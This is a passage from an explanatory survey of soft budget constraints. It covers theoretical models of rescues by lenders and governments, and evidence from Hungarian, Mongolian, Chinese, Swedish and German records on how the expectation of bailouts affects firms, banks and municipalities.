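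As before, a finished poor project pays V with probability a, and supervision costs c(a). The outside lender puts in 1 and must get 1 back on average. If it expects a success rate of â, it will demand 1/â when the project succeeds. The original lender keeps the rest and chooses a to maximise

a(V − 1/â) − c(a).

The original lender therefore supervises until c′(a) = V − 1/â, where â is the outside lender's guess of a. A single lender would continue until c′(a) = V. In equilibrium the guess is correct, so â = a. The original lender supervises less because part of any improvement goes to the outside lender, and this makes the project less worth finishing.

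This effect can be enough to prevent a rescue. Take the project from the last section that a skilled profit-seeking lender would save, with V = 2 and supervision costs of 0.75a². A single lender would make success certain and get 1.25 after paying for supervision, which justifies spending the second unit. With two lenders, the deal unravels:

1. If the outside lender expects certain success, it demands 1. That leaves the original lender with 1 from a success, so it supervises only enough for a 67 percent chance.
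2. If the outside lender expects 67 percent, it demands 1.5. The original lender would keep 0.5 and would aim for only 33 percent.
3. If the outside lender expects 33 percent, it would have to demand 3 from a project that pays at most 2.

The outside lender can't break even on any terms, so the project closes. The manager foresees this and doesn't apply. Society saves only 0.05 for each such project that isn't proposed, since these projects are nearly worth starting, but the lender avoids a loss of 0.75.

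The discipline arises because rival banks can't share what they know, which would normally be a defect. The economist Friedrich Hayek is best known for arguing that markets use scattered knowledge better than planners can. Dewatripont and Maskin called their perspective "un-Hayekian" because, in their model, information moves more easily inside one hierarchy than between rival banks.

They sketched other versions with the same result. The original lender and the manager might conspire to hide a success from the outside lender, or a larger number of creditors might find it harder to agree. Maskin and Xu describe a related model by Haizhou Huang and Chenggang Xu, in which two financiers hold different private information about how best to save a project. Each has reason to misreport what it knows, so closing the project may be better than picking a rescue plan at random. This works only if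 the financiers are independent of each other.

Dewatripont and Maskin also model competition between lenders of different sizes. A lender with enough money for rescues attracts managers with poor projects and loses money on them. Lenders too small to fund a project twice avoid those losses, so they can offer better terms to managers with good projects and drive the big lender out. But if finishing a poor project would be profitable even with weak supervision, small lenders attract poor projects too and supervise them less well, so the big lenders win. Splitting up finance therefore hardens budget constraints only for projects that need close supervision to be worth rescuing.

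A single overseer can undo this discipline even if the lenders stay separate. If it owns them all, it can read the original lender's files and provide the second unit itself. If the lenders are private but count on being rescued, they have less reason to be careful. In a model by Jean-Charles Rochet and Jean Tirole, which Maskin and Xu also cover, one bank has agreed to lend to another in distress. If the loan might ruin the lender, and the central bank would then rescue it, the lender has less reason to monitor the borrower. Berglöf and Roland showed in 1995 that a bank may even keep bad projects going to collect subsidies from a government that cares about total welfare.

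Competition among rescuers can help harden budget constraints. Yingyi Qian and Roland modelled local governments that control their own budgets and compete for outside investment by building infrastructure. A region that spends money on a failing factory has less left to attract investors, so rescues become more expensive. From the country's point of view, the regions build too much, because each ignores the capital that its neighbours lose. But this excess also discourages rescues, because a central government that built only what the country needed would give up less by rescuing the factory.

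Maskin and Xu's argument against market socialism also implies that competition for customers won't harden firms' budget constraints while finance stays centralised. That conclusion is less secure in Segal's model, where a rival's output can make a rescue pointless.

### Safety in numbers

An overseer that would let one competitor fail may still rescue several that fail together. *Collective Moral Hazard, Maturity Mismatch, and Systemic Bailouts* (Farhi and Tirole, 2012) summarises a 2007 model by Viral Acharya and Tanju Yorulmazer, in which two banks choose how similar their risks should be. If only one fails, the other can buy it at a profit, which gives the banks a reason to take different risks. If both fail, the authorities rescue both. The banks will take similar risks if the rescue is worth more to them than the chance to buy a failed rival.

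Economists call this problem "too many to fail". Janet Mitchell, whose work Maskin and Xu review, suggested that one reason authorities might give in is that each bank has information about its borrowers that nobody else has, and this is lost when the bank closes. The loss may be tolerable for one bank, but if many closed at once it could do more harm than keeping them open.

Suppose that each of two firms has a 10 percent chance of failing, and that the overseer rescues them only if both fail. If their risks are independent, both fail 1 percent of the time, and a failing firm has a 10 percent chance of rescue. If their risks are identical, neither fails without the other, so the overseer always rescues a failing firm.

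In the last section's example, managers with poor projects applied if they saw more than a 25 percent chance of rescue, so a 10 percent chance would keep them away and certain rescue would attract them. The overseer's rule and each firm's failure rate are the same in both cases. The firms need not be identical for managers with poor projects to apply. If ρ is the correlation between the firms' failures, a failing firm's chance of rescue is 0.1 + 0.9ρ, which passes 25 percent once ρ exceeds one-sixth. The 25 percent comes from invented payoffs, so the real threshold could be higher or lower, but more similar risks always bring firms closer to it.

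Adding more firms increases the reward for copying. If there are five firms and the overseer acts only when all five fail, a failing firm has a 1 in 10,000 chance of rescue if the firms' risks are independent, but is still certain of rescue if the firms are identical.

Farhi and Tirole showed that five firms may not need to coordinate. The banks in their model use short-term debt to expand, which leaves them short of money if a shock hits before their projects pay off. The authorities can help by making credit cheaper, but this affects the whole economy. Part of the cost depends on how much the banks need to borrow. The rest is more like a fixed cost, because cheap credit also finances worthless projects and damages the authorities' credibility. The authorities will therefore make credit cheaper only if enough banks are in trouble.

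If the authorities gain 0.4 from each bank they save and face a fixed cost of 3, they will step in for eight banks but not for seven. A bank that expects only three others to take a risk should be careful, because the authorities won't step in for four. If it expects nine others to take the risk, being careful means giving up profit to avoid a danger that the authorities will remove anyway. "It is unwise to play safely while everyone else gambles," Farhi and Tirole wrote. Either careful or reckless behavior can therefore persist among the banks, depending on what they expect of each other.

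Breaking large banks into smaller ones would achieve nothing in Farhi and Tirole's model, because the authorities respond to the total amount of trouble across banks. Farhi and Tirole also let banks choose how closely their shocks match those of other banks, and found that banks choose the closest match possible. Standard finance theory predicts the opposite, that a firm will prefer to take its risks when the rest of the economy is doing well.

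They had the 2008 financial crisis in mind. In January 2007, the off-balance-sheet vehicles that Citibank had promised to support had short-term debt equal to 77 percent of the bank's equity. For ABN Amro, the figure was 201 percent. The model predicts such widely shared exposure. But banks that had simply made the same mistake would have similar exposure, so these figures do not show that the banks were counting on a collective rescue.

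Enrico Perotti applied similar reasoning to post-socialist firms. In his model, as Maskin and Xu describe it, managers expect the government to prevent mass insolvency. When the government tightens bank credit to harden budgets and force reform, firms run short of cash and sell on credit to customers who may never pay. Once enough firms are close to insolvency, even those that could reform gamble on a collective bailout instead, so the policy leads to less reform.

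Competitors have a reason to copy each other only if the overseer lets at least some firms that fail alone go under. If it rescued all of them, each firm could take whatever risks it liked and still be safe. So an overseer that learned to refuse single rescues, but not mass ones, would make scattered failures rarer and joint failures more likely.

### When nobody wants to be the first to fail

Nosal and Ordoñez (2013) were more hopeful in *Uncertainty as Commitment*. They pointed out that when a bank gets into trouble, the government seldom knows whether the problem is isolated or widespread. In their model, a healthy bank can take over a failed one if the problem is isolated, so no public rescue is needed. A reasonably optimistic government therefore does not rescue the first bank in trouble, but waits to see whether others fail too.

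No bank wants to be that bank, so each tries to borrow slightly less than its rivals. In the basic model, this competition removes all the excessive borrowing, just as if the government could commit to refusing rescues. If luck also affects how much cash each bank has, borrowing slightly less than its rivals no longer guarantees a bank's safety, and competition removes only some of the excessive borrowing.

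Having more banks strengthens this effect, but one very large bank can undermine it. Rivals are less likely to be able to buy a bank that large, so the government will probably rescue it even if it fails first. The large bank can therefore borrow heavily, and the smaller banks need only be a little more careful than it is.

This is the best case for the view that competition can discipline firms under a single rescuer, but it depends on the government not knowing whether a bank's trouble is widespread. Nosal and Ordoñez found that if the timing of the bank's distress reveals this, the government has no reason to wait and the banks return to excessive borrowing. A better-informed overseer would lose this source of discipline, even if its knowledge helped it in other ways.

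### When winners pay for losers

An overseer that rescues every failing competitor needs money to do it, and successful competitors are an obvious source. Dewatripont and Maskin noted that a lender with all its capital tied up in two projects can still finish a poor one if the other succeeds, by using the successful project's return or borrowing against it. But managers have less reason to work for gains they expect to go to a failing rival.

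Suppose a manager can work harder at a personal cost of 1 and add 3 to the firm's return. If the manager keeps all of the extra return, the net gain is 2. If the overseer takes three-quarters of it to save a rival, the manager keeps only 0.75 and is better off not making the effort.

An overseer that cares about both the winner and its rival could promise to leave the winner's money alone, but may prefer to move it once the money exists and the rival is about to fail. This is the same commitment problem, now affecting the winner. It resembles the "ratchet effect", which Maskin and Xu trace to a 1985 model of planning by Xavier Freixas, Roger Guesnerie and Jean Tirole. Once the planner learns how much a firm can produce, it cannot commit to leaving the firm's incentives unchanged, so a firm may prefer to hide how much it can produce.

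Shared finances can therefore weaken discipline by giving competitors less to fear from losing and less to gain from winning. The harm would be smaller if the overseer had its own source of income or could pay for rescues with taxes that didn't depend on effort.

### What can motivate competitors that cannot fail

These models allow that some competitors could still try hard under an overseer that rescues everyone. Competitors may want things besides survival, and the overseer can reward them.

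A bonus can replace the threat of closure when the problem is effort. In the last section's version of Schaffer's game, the overseer got 10 if the manager worked and 3 if it had to rescue the firm. If shirking is worth 2 to the manager, a bonus slightly above 2 will get the manager to work and leave the overseer with almost 8, far more than it gets from a rescue. A credible threat of closure, though, would have cost nothing. Dewatripont and Maskin made a similar point about rewards for finishing a project early, which might make the lender unwilling to fund it at all. An overseer that counts the manager's gain as well as its own would mind paying a bonus less.

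Bonuses are less effective when project quality is hidden. A manager with a poor project cannot earn a bonus for a good one, but will apply anyway because he or she still gains 0.3 if the overseer finishes the project.

Reputation could deter such managers, however. If everyone can see which projects needed a rescue, and the embarrassment lowers a manager's payoff by 0.35, finishing a poor project leaves the manager with −0.05 instead of 0.3. The overseer would still carry out the rescue, which is worth 0.15 against 0.1 for closure, but the manager will not apply because rescue and closure are both unpleasant. Competitors may therefore be careful even when the overseer cannot refuse a rescue, if being rescued is embarrassing enough. Rescues seem less likely to be that embarrassing where they are common.

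Losing customers could also hurt even if a subsidy replaces the lost revenue, because a surgeon who wants to treat patients will still mind having too few. The hospital directors and fire chiefs in Kornai's account of the drive to expand believed in their work, and people like them would probably keep competing for patients or prestige, though a director who mainly wants a secure salary would have less reason to compete.

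None of these motives frees the workers, buildings and money that a failed project uses. A growth model by Huang and Xu, which Maskin and Xu summarise, helps show why this matters even if everyone does their best. Suppose that a research project takes 1 unit to begin and 2 more to finish, and that 60 percent of projects are good. A good project returns 4 and a bad one 1.5. An economy that stops bad projects after the initial stage spends an average of 2.2 per project and gets back 2.4, a return of 9 percent. An economy that finishes every project spends 3 on each and gets back an average of 3, so it only breaks even. Yet when a bad project needs just one more unit, spending it looks sensible because it brings in 1.5.

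### The slow projects that hard constraints kill

In the model so far, every unfinished project is a poor one, but some real projects take a long time because they are ambitious. Dewatripont and Maskin added very profitable projects that, like poor ones, need two payments. Only capable managers can run them, and the lender cannot tell these projects from poor ones until the end.

If lenders believe that an unfinished project is probably poor, they refuse the second payment. Capable managers foresee this and choose quick projects with smaller returns. Any project still unfinished is then poor, which confirms the lenders' belief. Economies can get stuck in this state even if almost all managers are capable.

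In the worked example, a lender that closes every unfinished project produces a surplus of 0.72 per project in the pool. Suppose the capable 60 percent could instead run slow projects that return 4, cost 2 and give their managers the usual 0.2, for a surplus of 2.2 each. An overseer that finishes every project would also attract the poor ones, which lose 0.5 each, but it would still produce 0.6 × 2.2 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 1.12 per project. This soft policy does better than closing unfinished projects as long as the slow projects return more than about 3.3.

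Dewatripont and Maskin thought this might help explain why German and Japanese companies, which relied more on long-term relationships with banks, seemed less focused on quick returns than American and British ones. They called their model highly stylised, and many other differences between these economies could account for the contrast.

Soft budget constraints can have other benefits. Huang and Xu found that they may suit an economy that is catching up by imitating others, because its research is less uncertain. In a model by Chong-en Bai and Yijiang Wang, also in Maskin and Xu's survey, a central body pays an agent to screen projects but cannot see how carefully the agent does it. The central body could commit to closing projects that the agent expects to lose money, but the best contract makes the agent finish some of them. This encourages better screening because it hurts careless agents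 more than careful ones.

These arguments don't justify rescuing every loser. The case for patience with slow projects depends on the chance that an unfinished project will turn out to be excellent, so it fails once the overseer knows the project is poor. A lender that cannot tell ambitious research projects from poor ones has to finish both or neither, but better screening could let an overseer fund the ambitious ones without also attracting the poor ones.

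## Company records from socialist economies and after

In the models, managers take on poor projects because they expect a rescue. Company accounts record which firms lost money and what happened to them next, but not what managers expected. The fullest set of accounts comes from Hungary. Commissioned by the Ministry of Industry, Kornai and Matits (1984), in *Softness of the Budget Constraint*, studied the balance sheets of every state firm there from 1975 to 1980. In 1980 there were 1,636 firms, and they took 113 figures from each.

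### Profit before and after redistribution

A firm's official profit already included the effects of many taxes and subsidies, so Kornai and Matits added back the taxes each firm had paid that year and subtracted its subsidies and exemptions. They called the result "original profit" and compared it with the profit left after all the state's transfers, including some made after official profit was calculated. A Finance Ministry study had counted 228 devices that affected profits. Kornai and Matits measured their combined effect, regardless of each one's official purpose.

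Profitability here is profit divided by the value of a firm's assets, so that large and small firms can be compared. For example, a firm with assets of 100 that lost 8 before payments to and from the state, and received 10 more from the state than it paid, had an original profitability of −8 percent and a final profitability of 2 percent.

In 1980, subsidies came to 1.09 times the firms' total original profit, and taxes came to 1.28 times. Across the whole economy, the correlation between original and final profitability was only about 0.22. In industry, it fell from 0.12 in 1978 to 0.07 in 1979 and to practically zero in 1980.

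High taxes alone would not produce such low correlations. If the state had taken 60 percent of every profit and covered 60 percent of every loss, the firms would have stayed in the same order and the correlation would have been exactly 1. With a correlation near zero, a factory's own earnings were almost no guide to how it would end the year. Kornai and Matits found that the link broke down mainly among firms with original losses and firms with extremely high profits. The state compensated the first group and taxed the second heavily, as the 1980 figures show:

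| All state firms, 1980 | Original profit | Official profit | After all redistribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of firms making a loss | 24.02% | 2.32% | 0.18% |
| Firms earning over 30% on assets | 168 | 68 | 8 |

In other words, about 390 firms would have lost money by themselves, and only three still showed a loss once the state had finished.

State farms were an exception. The correlation between their original and final profitability was 0.86 in 1979 and 0.73 in 1980. Kornai and Matits thought part of the reason might be that cooperatives, household plots and small private farms, which worked for profit, dominated agriculture, while state firms dominated industry. The state farms, and the officials who dealt with them, may have adapted to these producers. If so, competitors that an overseer doesn't support can impose some discipline on those it does.

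But the state also had less to even out in agriculture, where original profitability varied less than a quarter as much as in industry. It still narrowed the differences between state farms considerably, though the better farms mostly stayed ahead.

### Bonuses, investment and survival

Hungary's reformers had introduced profit shares so that workers would gain when their firm did well. Kornai and Matits found that loss-making firms also paid them, and introduced their results with the Dodo's verdict on the race in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, "Everybody has won, and all must have prizes." In most sectors and years, the shares had no clear relation to profit and worked more or less as a supplement proportional to wages. In the food industry, more profitable firms paid smaller shares.

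Kornai and Matits next asked whether profitable firms grew faster. The correlation between a firm's original profitability and its investment one to five years later ranged from −0.11 to 0.03. Correlations with final profitability were higher, reaching 0.30. Kornai and Matits treated all these figures as indistinguishable from zero, which seems too strong, because with some 1,600 firms chance alone would seldom produce a correlation above 0.05. But the pattern fits their argument, since firms invested a little more when the state had left them with more money, regardless of what they had earned themselves.

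Survival depended even less on profit. More than 20 percent of firms made original losses permanently, yet over five years the authorities closed or merged only 6.5 firms for every 100 that operated throughout. Kornai and Matits compared firms about to disappear with survivors in several industries in 1978 and 1979, and found that the disappearing firms had been more profitable in seven of nine comparisons. In light industry in 1978, for example, they had earned 21 percent on their assets before redistribution, against 9 percent for the survivors.

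These comparisons rest on few firms, since only about twenty disappeared in an average year. The state could also rescue a weak firm by merging a profitable one into it, which may explain some of the disappearances. Either way, a manager who watched other firms would have had little reason to think that profit helped a firm survive.

The results surprised Kornai and Matits, who had expected the 1968 reform to have hardened budget constraints at least somewhat. In the late 1970s officials repeatedly promised stricter financial discipline and took several measures to achieve it. The 1980 accounts, the first that could have reflected the change, showed no sign of it.

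### What the accounts leave open

Kornai and Matits wrote that their figures could support the hypothesis of soft budget constraints but not prove it. One difficulty is that the state also set many prices. If it forced a firm to sell below cost, the state had caused the firm's original loss, and the subsidy only made up for it. They thought this didn't matter for their question, because the transfers had the same combined effect whatever the reason for them.

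How the state subsidizes a loss-making company affects the company's discipline. Suppose that a dairy spends 12 on each crate of milk and the state makes it sell the crate for 10. If the dairy gets a fixed subsidy of 3 a crate, it earns 1, but it will lose 1 if it lets its costs rise to 14. If the state instead covers whatever the dairy loses, rising costs don't threaten it. One year's accounts can look much the same under both arrangements, because each shows a loss that a subsidy removes, but only the second is a soft budget constraint.

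The Hungarian figures fit the second arrangement better. Fixed subsidies would have left the most wasteful firms with losses, but almost no firm made a loss in 1980. Kornai and Matits also described rules that changed continually, partly because firms lobbied to change them. They thought modest redistribution under clear and stable rules might leave budget constraints hard, but that Hungary had gone far beyond that.

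Popov (2020), in *A myth of soft budget constraints in socialist economies*, argues that economists have misread subsidies in those economies. He grants that subsidies were common but says they were selective, with the state using industrial policy to support some industries at the expense of others. He reasons that if budget constraints had been soft everywhere, the state would have run large deficits and fuelled inflation. But the Soviet budget deficit was only 1 to 2 percent of GDP in the first half of the 1980s, and he puts inflation at no more than a few percent a year. Soviet subsidies were nearly 14 percent of national product in 1989, but over 70 percent went to farming and food.

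This is a good reason not to treat every socialist subsidy as a bailout, since many subsidies kept food cheap. It is a weaker argument against soft budget constraints in Kornai's sense, because a state that covers some firms' losses by taxing profitable firms doesn't need to run a deficit. In Hungary in 1980, taxes on state firms exceeded the subsidies.

The Hungarian records also do not clearly show the selective pattern that Popov describes. Kornai and Matits looked for signs that the state favoured priority sectors, big firms, a special list of about fifty large firms, or firms with good connections, but the results were inconclusive. The only criterion they could confirm was profitability, and firms with larger losses received more help. Popov's figures are mostly Soviet, though, and the two countries may have differed.

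### Paternalism or the plan

The accounts record how much money the state gave each firm, but not why. Kornai attributed the support to paternalism, while *The Soft Budget Constraint at 40* attributes it to the planners' material balances, which could not absorb the loss of a steelworks. The Hungarian data help test these explanations because they date from after 1968, when most compulsory output targets had gone. If the material balances had been the only reason loss-making firms survived, some of those firms should have begun to fail, but very few did.

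The company records also do not explain some of what Kornai and Matits found. Planners who needed steel had a reason to keep a steelworks open, but no obvious reason to pay its workers a share of profits it had not made. Paternalism would explain both decisions, and so would a wish to avoid trouble with the workers.

However, physical planning had not vanished from Hungary. In *Reform and Financial Institutional System in Hungary*, Asztalos, Bokros and Surányi (1984) complained that the banks were still subordinate to the state budget and to plan decisions made mainly in physical terms. So planning may have continued to protect firms through the banks after compulsory targets ended. The material-balance explanation could also be right about how soft budget constraints began, even if other motives kept them going.

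A better test would come from a country that had stopped planning altogether but kept some of its firms in state hands.

### What Mongolian managers expected

Mongolia began to abandon central planning in 1990 and soon sold off most of its larger firms, often keeping a block of shares for the state. *Which Enterprises (Believe They) Have Soft Budgets?* (Anderson, Korsun and Murrell, 2000) reports a mid-1996 survey of 249 of these firms. The researchers asked managers directly how much help they expected from the government, which other researchers had to infer. They described a sudden fall in revenue, due to unfortunate market conditions, that might force layoffs, and managers rated the help they would expect from 0 (none) to 10 (enough to replace all the lost revenue).

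Seventy-three percent answered 0. Anderson and colleagues assumed that most of these firms had soft budget constraints in late 1990, so expectations seem to have changed greatly in less than six years. They asked about bad luck because they doubted that managers would admit to expecting help with their own mistakes. Even fewer managers may therefore have expected a rescue after bad management. But the survey left out railways, airlines and utilities, which a government might find hardest to let fail.

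Managers were most likely to expect help in firms that the central government partly owned, where 47 percent expected at least some, compared with 28 percent where a local government held shares and 19 percent where the state held none. A firm's profits, productivity, number of workers and past provision of welfare services under socialism made no clear difference to whether managers expected help. Managers in more concentrated markets expected somewhat more help, though this result was less consistent.

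The central government might have kept shares in the firms it would have rescued anyway. To correct for this, Anderson and colleagues used facts that had influenced how much the state kept but should not have affected rescues in 1996, such as the date when officials approved a firm's privatisation plan. The correction increased the estimated effect of central ownership. In one model, central ownership raised the probability that a firm expected help by 71 percentage points. The raw gap between centrally owned and fully private firms was only 28 points, so the larger estimate depends heavily on the correction. The direction of the effect was the same in every version.

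Local governments in Mongolia could not borrow and had little control over their own revenue, so rescuing a factory meant giving up something else. An exception was the industrial city of Darhan, which had overspent its 1995 budget by 54 percent, apparently with the central government covering the difference. Local government ownership of shares there raised a firm's expectation of rescue about as much as central government ownership did. This fits the theory that an overseer short of money rescues less, but one city is weak evidence.

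Mongolia also shows that soft budget constraints can outlast central planning. Officials told Anderson and colleagues that their main aim was to protect jobs in the short term. That aim is closer to paternalism, or to seeking votes, than to a central planner's task of matching steel supplies to planned uses.

### Hungary's bankruptcy law

Hungary tried to harden budget constraints by law. From January 1992, a manager whose firm was more than 90 days late in paying a debt of any size to any creditor had eight days to file for reorganisation or liquidation. Gray, Schlorke and Szanyi, in *Hungary's bankruptcy experience, 1992-93*, counted more than 25,000 cases, far more than lawmakers had expected.

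The Hungarian government made filing compulsory because creditors would not act on their own. Szanyi (2002), in *Bankruptcy Regulations, Policy Credibility and Asset Transfers in Hungary*, pointed out that the state owned the largest debtors, the main banks and many of the suppliers the debtors owed money to. Everybody had reason to wait for the state to write off the debts. Other countries left officials more room to back down. Romanian governments repeatedly announced that big, ailing companies would go through bankruptcy, then retreated when the opposition attacked them. The Czech government exempted the companies in its voucher privatisation scheme from bankruptcy.

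According to Szanyi, the Hungarian threat worked. Many managers of large state firms had spent 1990 and 1991 waiting for a bailout. Once the law was in force, the state intervened directly to save only one or two dozen firms, and managers began to believe they had to save themselves. The debt on the central bank's list of firms with seriously overdue debts fell from nearly 200 billion forints in April 1992 to 74 billion at the end of the year.

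It is hard to say how much of this the law achieved, because privatisation sped up at the same time. Privatisation gave managers a chance to own the firms they ran, or at least to influence the sale. They may have worked harder because they hoped for that reward, because they feared bankruptcy, or both. Szanyi credited the two policies together.

Mark Schaffer, who had devised the early rescue game with one overseer and one manager, doubted that soft budget constraints had been so serious a problem. *Do Firms in Transition Economies have Soft Budget Constraints?* (Schaffer, 1997) noted that overdue bills between firms were no larger than in Western economies. Bonin and Schaffer (1999) argued in *Revisiting Hungary's Bankruptcy Episode* that banks and suppliers were already refusing credit to failing firms before the bankruptcy law took effect. They thought the law's compulsory filing rule,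 which lasted eighteen months, mainly worsened a credit shortage and disrupted the economy.

Much of this dispute concerns a surge of bad loans at Hungarian banks in 1992. Bonin and Schaffer (1995), in *Banks, firms, bad debts and bankruptcy in Hungary 1991-4*, found that the share of bank credit held by very unprofitable firms hardly changed that year. They inferred that the banks were discovering old bad loans rather than making new ones. Szanyi replied that less than 40 percent of the firms' bank debt in 1992 dated from 1990 or earlier, and that letting a failing borrower replace an old loan with a new one is itself a soft budget constraint.

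Szanyi is right that a bank can keep a failing firm alive by renewing its loans, without increasing the firm's share of credit. A steady share therefore doesn't show that the banks were strict, but it is evidence against the idea that they were lending extra money to the worst firms.

Both sides agree that the state was a lax creditor. Schaffer thought unpaid taxes had become the main source of soft budget constraints in the countries reforming fastest. In Hungary, firms' and institutions' debts to the social-security system, including interest and fines, grew from 54 billion forints in 1991 to 223 billion in 1995. Inflation accounts for part of that rise, but Szanyi accepted that firms had probably shifted some debts from banks and suppliers to the state. A rule that forces failing firms to file for bankruptcy is weaker if one large creditor doesn't insist on payment.

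Gray and colleagues found that even firms in liquidation were likely to survive indefinitely. Szanyi explained that the way liquidators were paid gave them a reason to keep firms running. Keeping them running may have saved some viable businesses, but it also made the 25,000 cases a poor measure of how many firms failed.

The government was also much softer on banks than on firms. According to the IMF (1997), the government effectively recapitalised banks four times between 1991 and 1994 while doing little to make them reform. Banks that counted on new capital could have softened firms' budget constraints again. Szanyi thought the damage was limited, because the banks generally didn't cancel the debts of working firms and were preparing for sale to foreign owners.

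### Surplus workers and failing firms in China

*Causes of the Soft Budget Constraint* (Li and Liang, 1998) used Chinese company records from the period of enterprise reform to test three theories of why state firms lost money. It found that surplus staff outside production, investments with below-average returns and excessive bonuses had all added to the losses of loss-making firms. The surplus staff are consistent with the state wanting firms to provide jobs, whereas the poor investments fit the Dewatripont-Maskin model better. Since all three factors mattered, no single theory accounts for the losses.

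China later cut its state workforce. In 1997 a government commission predicted that 15 to 20 million surplus state workers would lose their jobs, according to *Redundancies in Chinese State Enterprises*. Batson (2017), in *Layoffs and the limits of state-enterprise reform*, quotes a finding by Berkowitz, Ma and Nishioka that employment in state firms fell by 62.9 percent between 1998 and 2007, while employment in private firms grew more than sevenfold.

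State firms became more profitable over the same period, but Berkowitz and colleagues found that, apart from the top firms under central control, they did so without impressive productivity gains. The state put less pressure on them to employ people they didn't need, and privileged access to capital let them replace workers with machinery. Higher profits are therefore weak evidence that their budget constraints had hardened, since a firm can become more profitable by shedding surplus workers while still getting money on better terms than its rivals.

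A state may rescue firms because it owns them or because it needs them to keep people in work. Lixing Li (2008), in *Employment burden, government ownership and soft budget constraints*, tested both explanations on a survey of Chinese firms and found support only for the employment one. This implies that privatisation alone would not end the rescues. Li concluded that China needed a sound social security system to relieve firms of the burden of supporting workers.

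The Mongolian survey found nearly the opposite. Ownership mattered a great deal, and past welfare duties did not matter at all. Anderson and colleagues had warned that China might be different. Older Chinese state firms paid their own retired workers' pensions, while Mongolia had a central pension system even under socialism, so each finding could be right for its own country.

Soft budget constraints persisted in China after the layoffs. *Zombie Firms and Soft Budget Constraints in the Chinese Stock Market* covers listed companies from 2012 to 2016, including "zombies", which survive only because others keep supporting them. The zombies received bank credit and government subsidies. They also employed more people than they needed, which brought them more subsidies.

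Cause and effect are hard to tell apart in these records. Officials may have pressed a firm to keep surplus workers and then paid it for doing so. Or the firm may have put off layoffs because it already expected a subsidy, in which case the soft budget constraint came first. The accounts would show surplus workers and a state payment in both cases.

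## Natural and laboratory experiments on the expectation of rescue

Overseers mostly rescue organisations that are already in trouble, so simply comparing them with other organisations is misleading. Suppose several towns lose their main employer, borrow heavily to keep services running, and then get help from the government. They will have more debt than other towns even if none of them expected help. But if they use the help to pay off loans, they may end up with less debt than other towns, even if they had borrowed more because they expected a rescue.

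Researchers therefore look for something that changes an organisation's chance of rescue without otherwise affecting its finances. Occasionally a court or legislature makes such a change for unrelated reasons, creating what economists call a natural experiment. In a laboratory, researchers can make the change themselves, but with volunteers playing for small sums.

### Swedish municipalities

From 1979 to 1992, Sweden's central government made 1,408 discretionary grants to local governments, or about 100 a year in a country with fewer than 300 municipalities. *Dynamic Commitment and the Soft Budget Constraint* (Pettersson-Lidbom, 2010) used these grants to estimate how much more a municipality borrows when its budget constraint is soft. On average, municipalities with a soft constraint owed over a fifth more than they would have with a hard one. The extra debt equalled about 3.5 percent of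 personal income.

No register shows what a municipal treasurer expects. Pettersson-Lidbom and Dahlberg (2003), in *An Empirical Approach for Evaluating Soft Budget Constraints*, had earlier proposed a way to infer it, using 1,697 bailouts of 286 local governments between 1974 and 1992. They assumed that municipalities form their expectations rationally, which means using the available evidence without making systematic mistakes. Their method has two steps:

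1. Estimate each municipality's chance of a rescue from its own past rescues or from rescues of other municipalities.
2. Compare the municipalities' debts with these estimated chances, rather than with the rescues that actually happened.

The second step leaves out rescues that nobody could have predicted from the record, such as help after a sudden factory closure. But the method works only if past rescues affect today's debt through expectations alone.

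Pettersson-Lidbom and Dahlberg used a municipality's own history to estimate its expectations, and found that it borrows 6 to 10 percent more if it is certain of a rescue than if it sees no chance of one. The effect of rescues of neighbouring municipalities was roughly four times as large, which would be 24 to 40 percent. The 2010 estimate seems to fall between these two ranges.

The two papers cover different years and different numbers of grants, which could explain some of the gap. The choice of evidence about expectations probably matters too. A municipality's own past rescue brought it money, which may have reduced its need to borrow and so hidden part of the effect of expecting another rescue. A neighbour's rescue brings it no money, but neighbouring towns often depend on the same industries. When those industries decline, the towns may all borrow more and need help at about the same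 time, whatever they expect. The estimate from a municipality's own history may therefore be too low, and the estimate from its neighbours too high.

If the neighbour effect is even partly real, rescuing one municipality also softens the budget constraints of others. This would support Kornai's view that organisations come to expect rescue by watching what happens around them.

An extra 20 percent of debt is a lot for a town to repay, but it is far from the all-or-nothing response in the models, where every manager with a poor project applies once a rescue is likely enough. The 20 percent is also the effect of moving from no chance of rescue to certainty. If the effect is proportional, a municipality whose expected chance rose from 30 to 60 percent would borrow about 6 percent more. The extra debt is not necessarily waste, since a town might borrow to build a school it needs.

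The terms of a rescue could also change the response. *Assist or desist?* examines a Swedish programme that required 36 troubled municipalities to cut costs and balance their budgets before they received a grant. A municipality that expects help on those terms has less to gain from overspending, so an average across many grants could hide large differences between them.

### German savings banks

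Until 2001, a German savings bank could not legally become insolvent. Local governments owned the banks, and the state guaranteed their debts. Commercial banks complained that this gave savings banks an unfair advantage. After a lawsuit at the European Court of Justice, the European Union ordered Germany in July 2001 to end the guarantees. German law then gave savings banks the "ability to become insolvent".

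Gropp, Gruendl and Guettler (2014), in *The Impact of Public Guarantees on Bank Risk-Taking*, used this change as a natural experiment. No banking crisis had prompted the change, so the banks were not simply reacting to one. Most savings banks were also small, with average assets of €1.8 billion, so they had little reason to expect the government would still rescue them to prevent wider damage.

In theory, ending the guarantee could make the banks more careful or more reckless. If the state guarantees a bank's debts, its creditors have little reason to watch it or to charge it more for taking risks, which encourages risk-taking. But a guarantee also lets the bank borrow cheaply. This raises the value of its future profits, which economists call its charter value, and gives it more to lose by failing.

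In a 2012 draft of the paper, Gropp and colleagues followed 87,702 business customers of 452 savings banks from 1996 to 2006. They used ratios from each customer's accounts, such as profits to assets, to score how safe it was. After the guarantees ended, the average customer's score improved by 7.7 percent, even though Germany had a recession in 2002 and 2003, which would normally have made borrowers look worse. The average loan shrank by 17.5 percent, or about €102,000, and customers paid 0.88 percentage points more interest despite being safer.

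Customers' average score rose by 0.29 at the savings banks that had lent to riskier customers before 2001, compared with 0.08 at the more cautious savings banks. The overall average before the change was 2.36. This fits the moral hazard explanation, though unusually risky lenders might have drifted back towards the average without any change in the law.

The banks were especially careful about new customers, whose scores rose by 0.49, compared with 0.13 for existing ones. This is roughly what we would expect from Dewatripont and Maskin's model, in which the prospect of failure works mainly by keeping poor projects from starting.

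Gropp and colleagues also found that the savings banks were already lending more safely in 2001–2003, before they had lost all their protection. Until July 2005, the guarantee covered new debts that would fall due by the end of 2015. The savings banks' own support fund did not announce until December 2003 that riskier members would have to pay more into it, so that reform is unlikely to explain the earlier change.

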